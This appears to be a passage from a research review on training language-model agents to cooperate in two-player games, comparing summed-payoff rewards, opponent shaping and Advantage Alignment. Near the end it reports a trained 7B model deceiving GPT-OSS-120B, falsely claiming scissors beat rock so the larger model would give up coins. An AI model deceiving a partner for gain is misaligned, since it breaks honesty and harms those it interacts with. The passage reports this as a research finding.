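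Generosity with the losing hand explains only a small part of the loss. An agent that claimed everything with the winning hand and nothing with the losing one would average 25 points against a greedy partner, 2.5 less than a selfish model would. The trained cooperators averaged 17.5, so they must have received at most 3.5 coins per round with the winning hand, when claiming all ten would have got them five. They gave away coins that were worth ten times as much to them as to their partner. A model trained on the sum of both players' payoffs might do better if it also met greedy partners during training, since claiming more coins from them with the winning hand raises the sum.

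The table can also be read as a game in which each developer chooses how to train one model. A model trained on its own payoff earns slightly more than one trained on summed payoffs if the other developer chooses summed payoffs (50.6 against 49.9), and much more if the other developer trains on its own model's payoff (27.5 against 17.5). A developer who cares only about its own model's payoff therefore has no reason to choose summed payoffs, even though two models trained that way earn the most together.

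Garcia Segura and colleagues describe a similar problem in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They studied *opponent shaping*, in which an agent learns to influence how its partner learns. Their "shaper" updates its policy only after its partner has made several updates, so it can learn which behavior steers the partner in a useful direction. When trained on its own payoff, the shaper earned 3.96 points per round and its partner earned 0.10.

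They then considered giving the shaper the sum of both payoffs, but this moved the game's equilibrium to the shaper cooperating and its partner defecting. They got mutual cooperation by instead raising only the shaper's payoff for that outcome. The shaper's training reward then averaged 5.88 per round, and its partner earned 2.86.

The payoffs explain the difference. They are close to 4, 3, 1 and 0, and the raised payoff is close to 6:

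| Shaper's reward | Both cooperate | Shaper cooperates, partner defects | Shaper defects, partner cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of both payoffs | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Bonus for mutual cooperation | 6 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

With the sum, the shaper prefers being exploited (4) to mutual defection (2), so it loses reward whenever it punishes a defector. The bonus makes being exploited the worst outcome, which gives the shaper a reason to defect until its partner cooperates. It rewards a particular joint outcome rather than any gain to the partner.

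### Caring only about partners that cooperate

Advantage Alignment gives an agent a similar reason to withhold cooperation, but does so through the policy update. The agent still trains on its own payoff. Like the update method of Mohamed and colleagues, Advantage Alignment adds a score for the partner to the agent's own when deciding whether to make a move more likely. Each score is an *advantage*, meaning how much better things went for that player than expected, and the total is

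own advantage + w × (partner's advantage)

where w is proportional to the sum of the agent's own recent advantages. If the agent has been doing well, w is positive and moves that help the partner become more likely. If it has been doing badly, w is negative and those moves become less likely.

Suppose a generous move has an advantage of −0.4 for the agent and 2 for its partner. The agent multiplies its partner's advantage by a weight w, whose sign depends on how well the agent has done recently. If it has done well and w = 0.5, the total is −0.4 + 0.5 × 2 = 0.6, so the agent learns to make the generous move. If it has done badly and w = −0.5, the total is −0.4 − 0.5 × 2 = −1.4, so it learns to avoid the move.

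In Trust-and-Split, these agents lost little to selfish models (26.2 against 30.0) and earned 41.6 with each other. They are also the only partners in the table against which a selfish model earns less than any other model does. When Piche and colleagues froze one of these agents and trained a new selfish model against it, the new model learned to cooperate.

Pairs trained with this protection earned about 8 points less per player than pairs trained on summed payoffs, and two of the eight runs ended in greedy play. A developer who controls both agents would therefore do better with the summed reward. Training also requires the partner's advantages, and therefore its rewards, although the finished model can play without them. The method failed in all three runs with Olmo 3, a model from another family, whose answers became malformed after about 400 training steps.

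### From two actions to deployed agents

A two-action game is useful for comparing training rewards because the prompt gives the payoffs and each action is clearly either cooperation or defection. An agent that negotiates a contract or shares a server with other programs would have to work out what its partner wants, and its developer would have to express both parties' interests in comparable units before adding them. Penalizing defection in these settings would also require someone to decide which of the many possible messages count as defection.

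Language models can behave differently even in closely related games. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested existing models without training them on the games, and all of them cooperated less in a Prisoner's Dilemma than in a public goods game. Piche and colleagues also noticed that a model's behavior could depend on the required answer format. A model's cooperation rate in one game with one prompt is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in other games or with other prompts.

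Single-token games also leave out exploitation through conversation. In Trust-and-Split, Piche and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on its own payoff against GPT-OSS-120B, which they kept fixed and set to reason only briefly. After about 50 training steps, the smaller model began to exploit GPT-OSS-120B. Sometimes, when it held scissors against rock, it told GPT-OSS-120B that scissors beat rock and asked it to claim fewer coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted. This shows how a cooperative model can lose to a manipulative one, but it doesn't test whether prosocial training would withstand such manipulation, because GPT-OSS-120B had not been trained on summed payoffs.

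*A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment* (Tennant et al., 2025) describes reward functions written in advance as simple, inflexible, and unable to adapt to users who want different things. It proposes combining these functions with reward models learned from people's preferences, so that a few fixed values remain explicit while the rest can vary.

All the experiments described here that train language models on payoffs have two players, and summed payoffs were tested against selfish models in only one game. With more players, credit assignment under a summed reward would be harder. Retaliation would also be less precise, because a model that stops contributing to a shared good to punish a defector also harms the players who cooperated.
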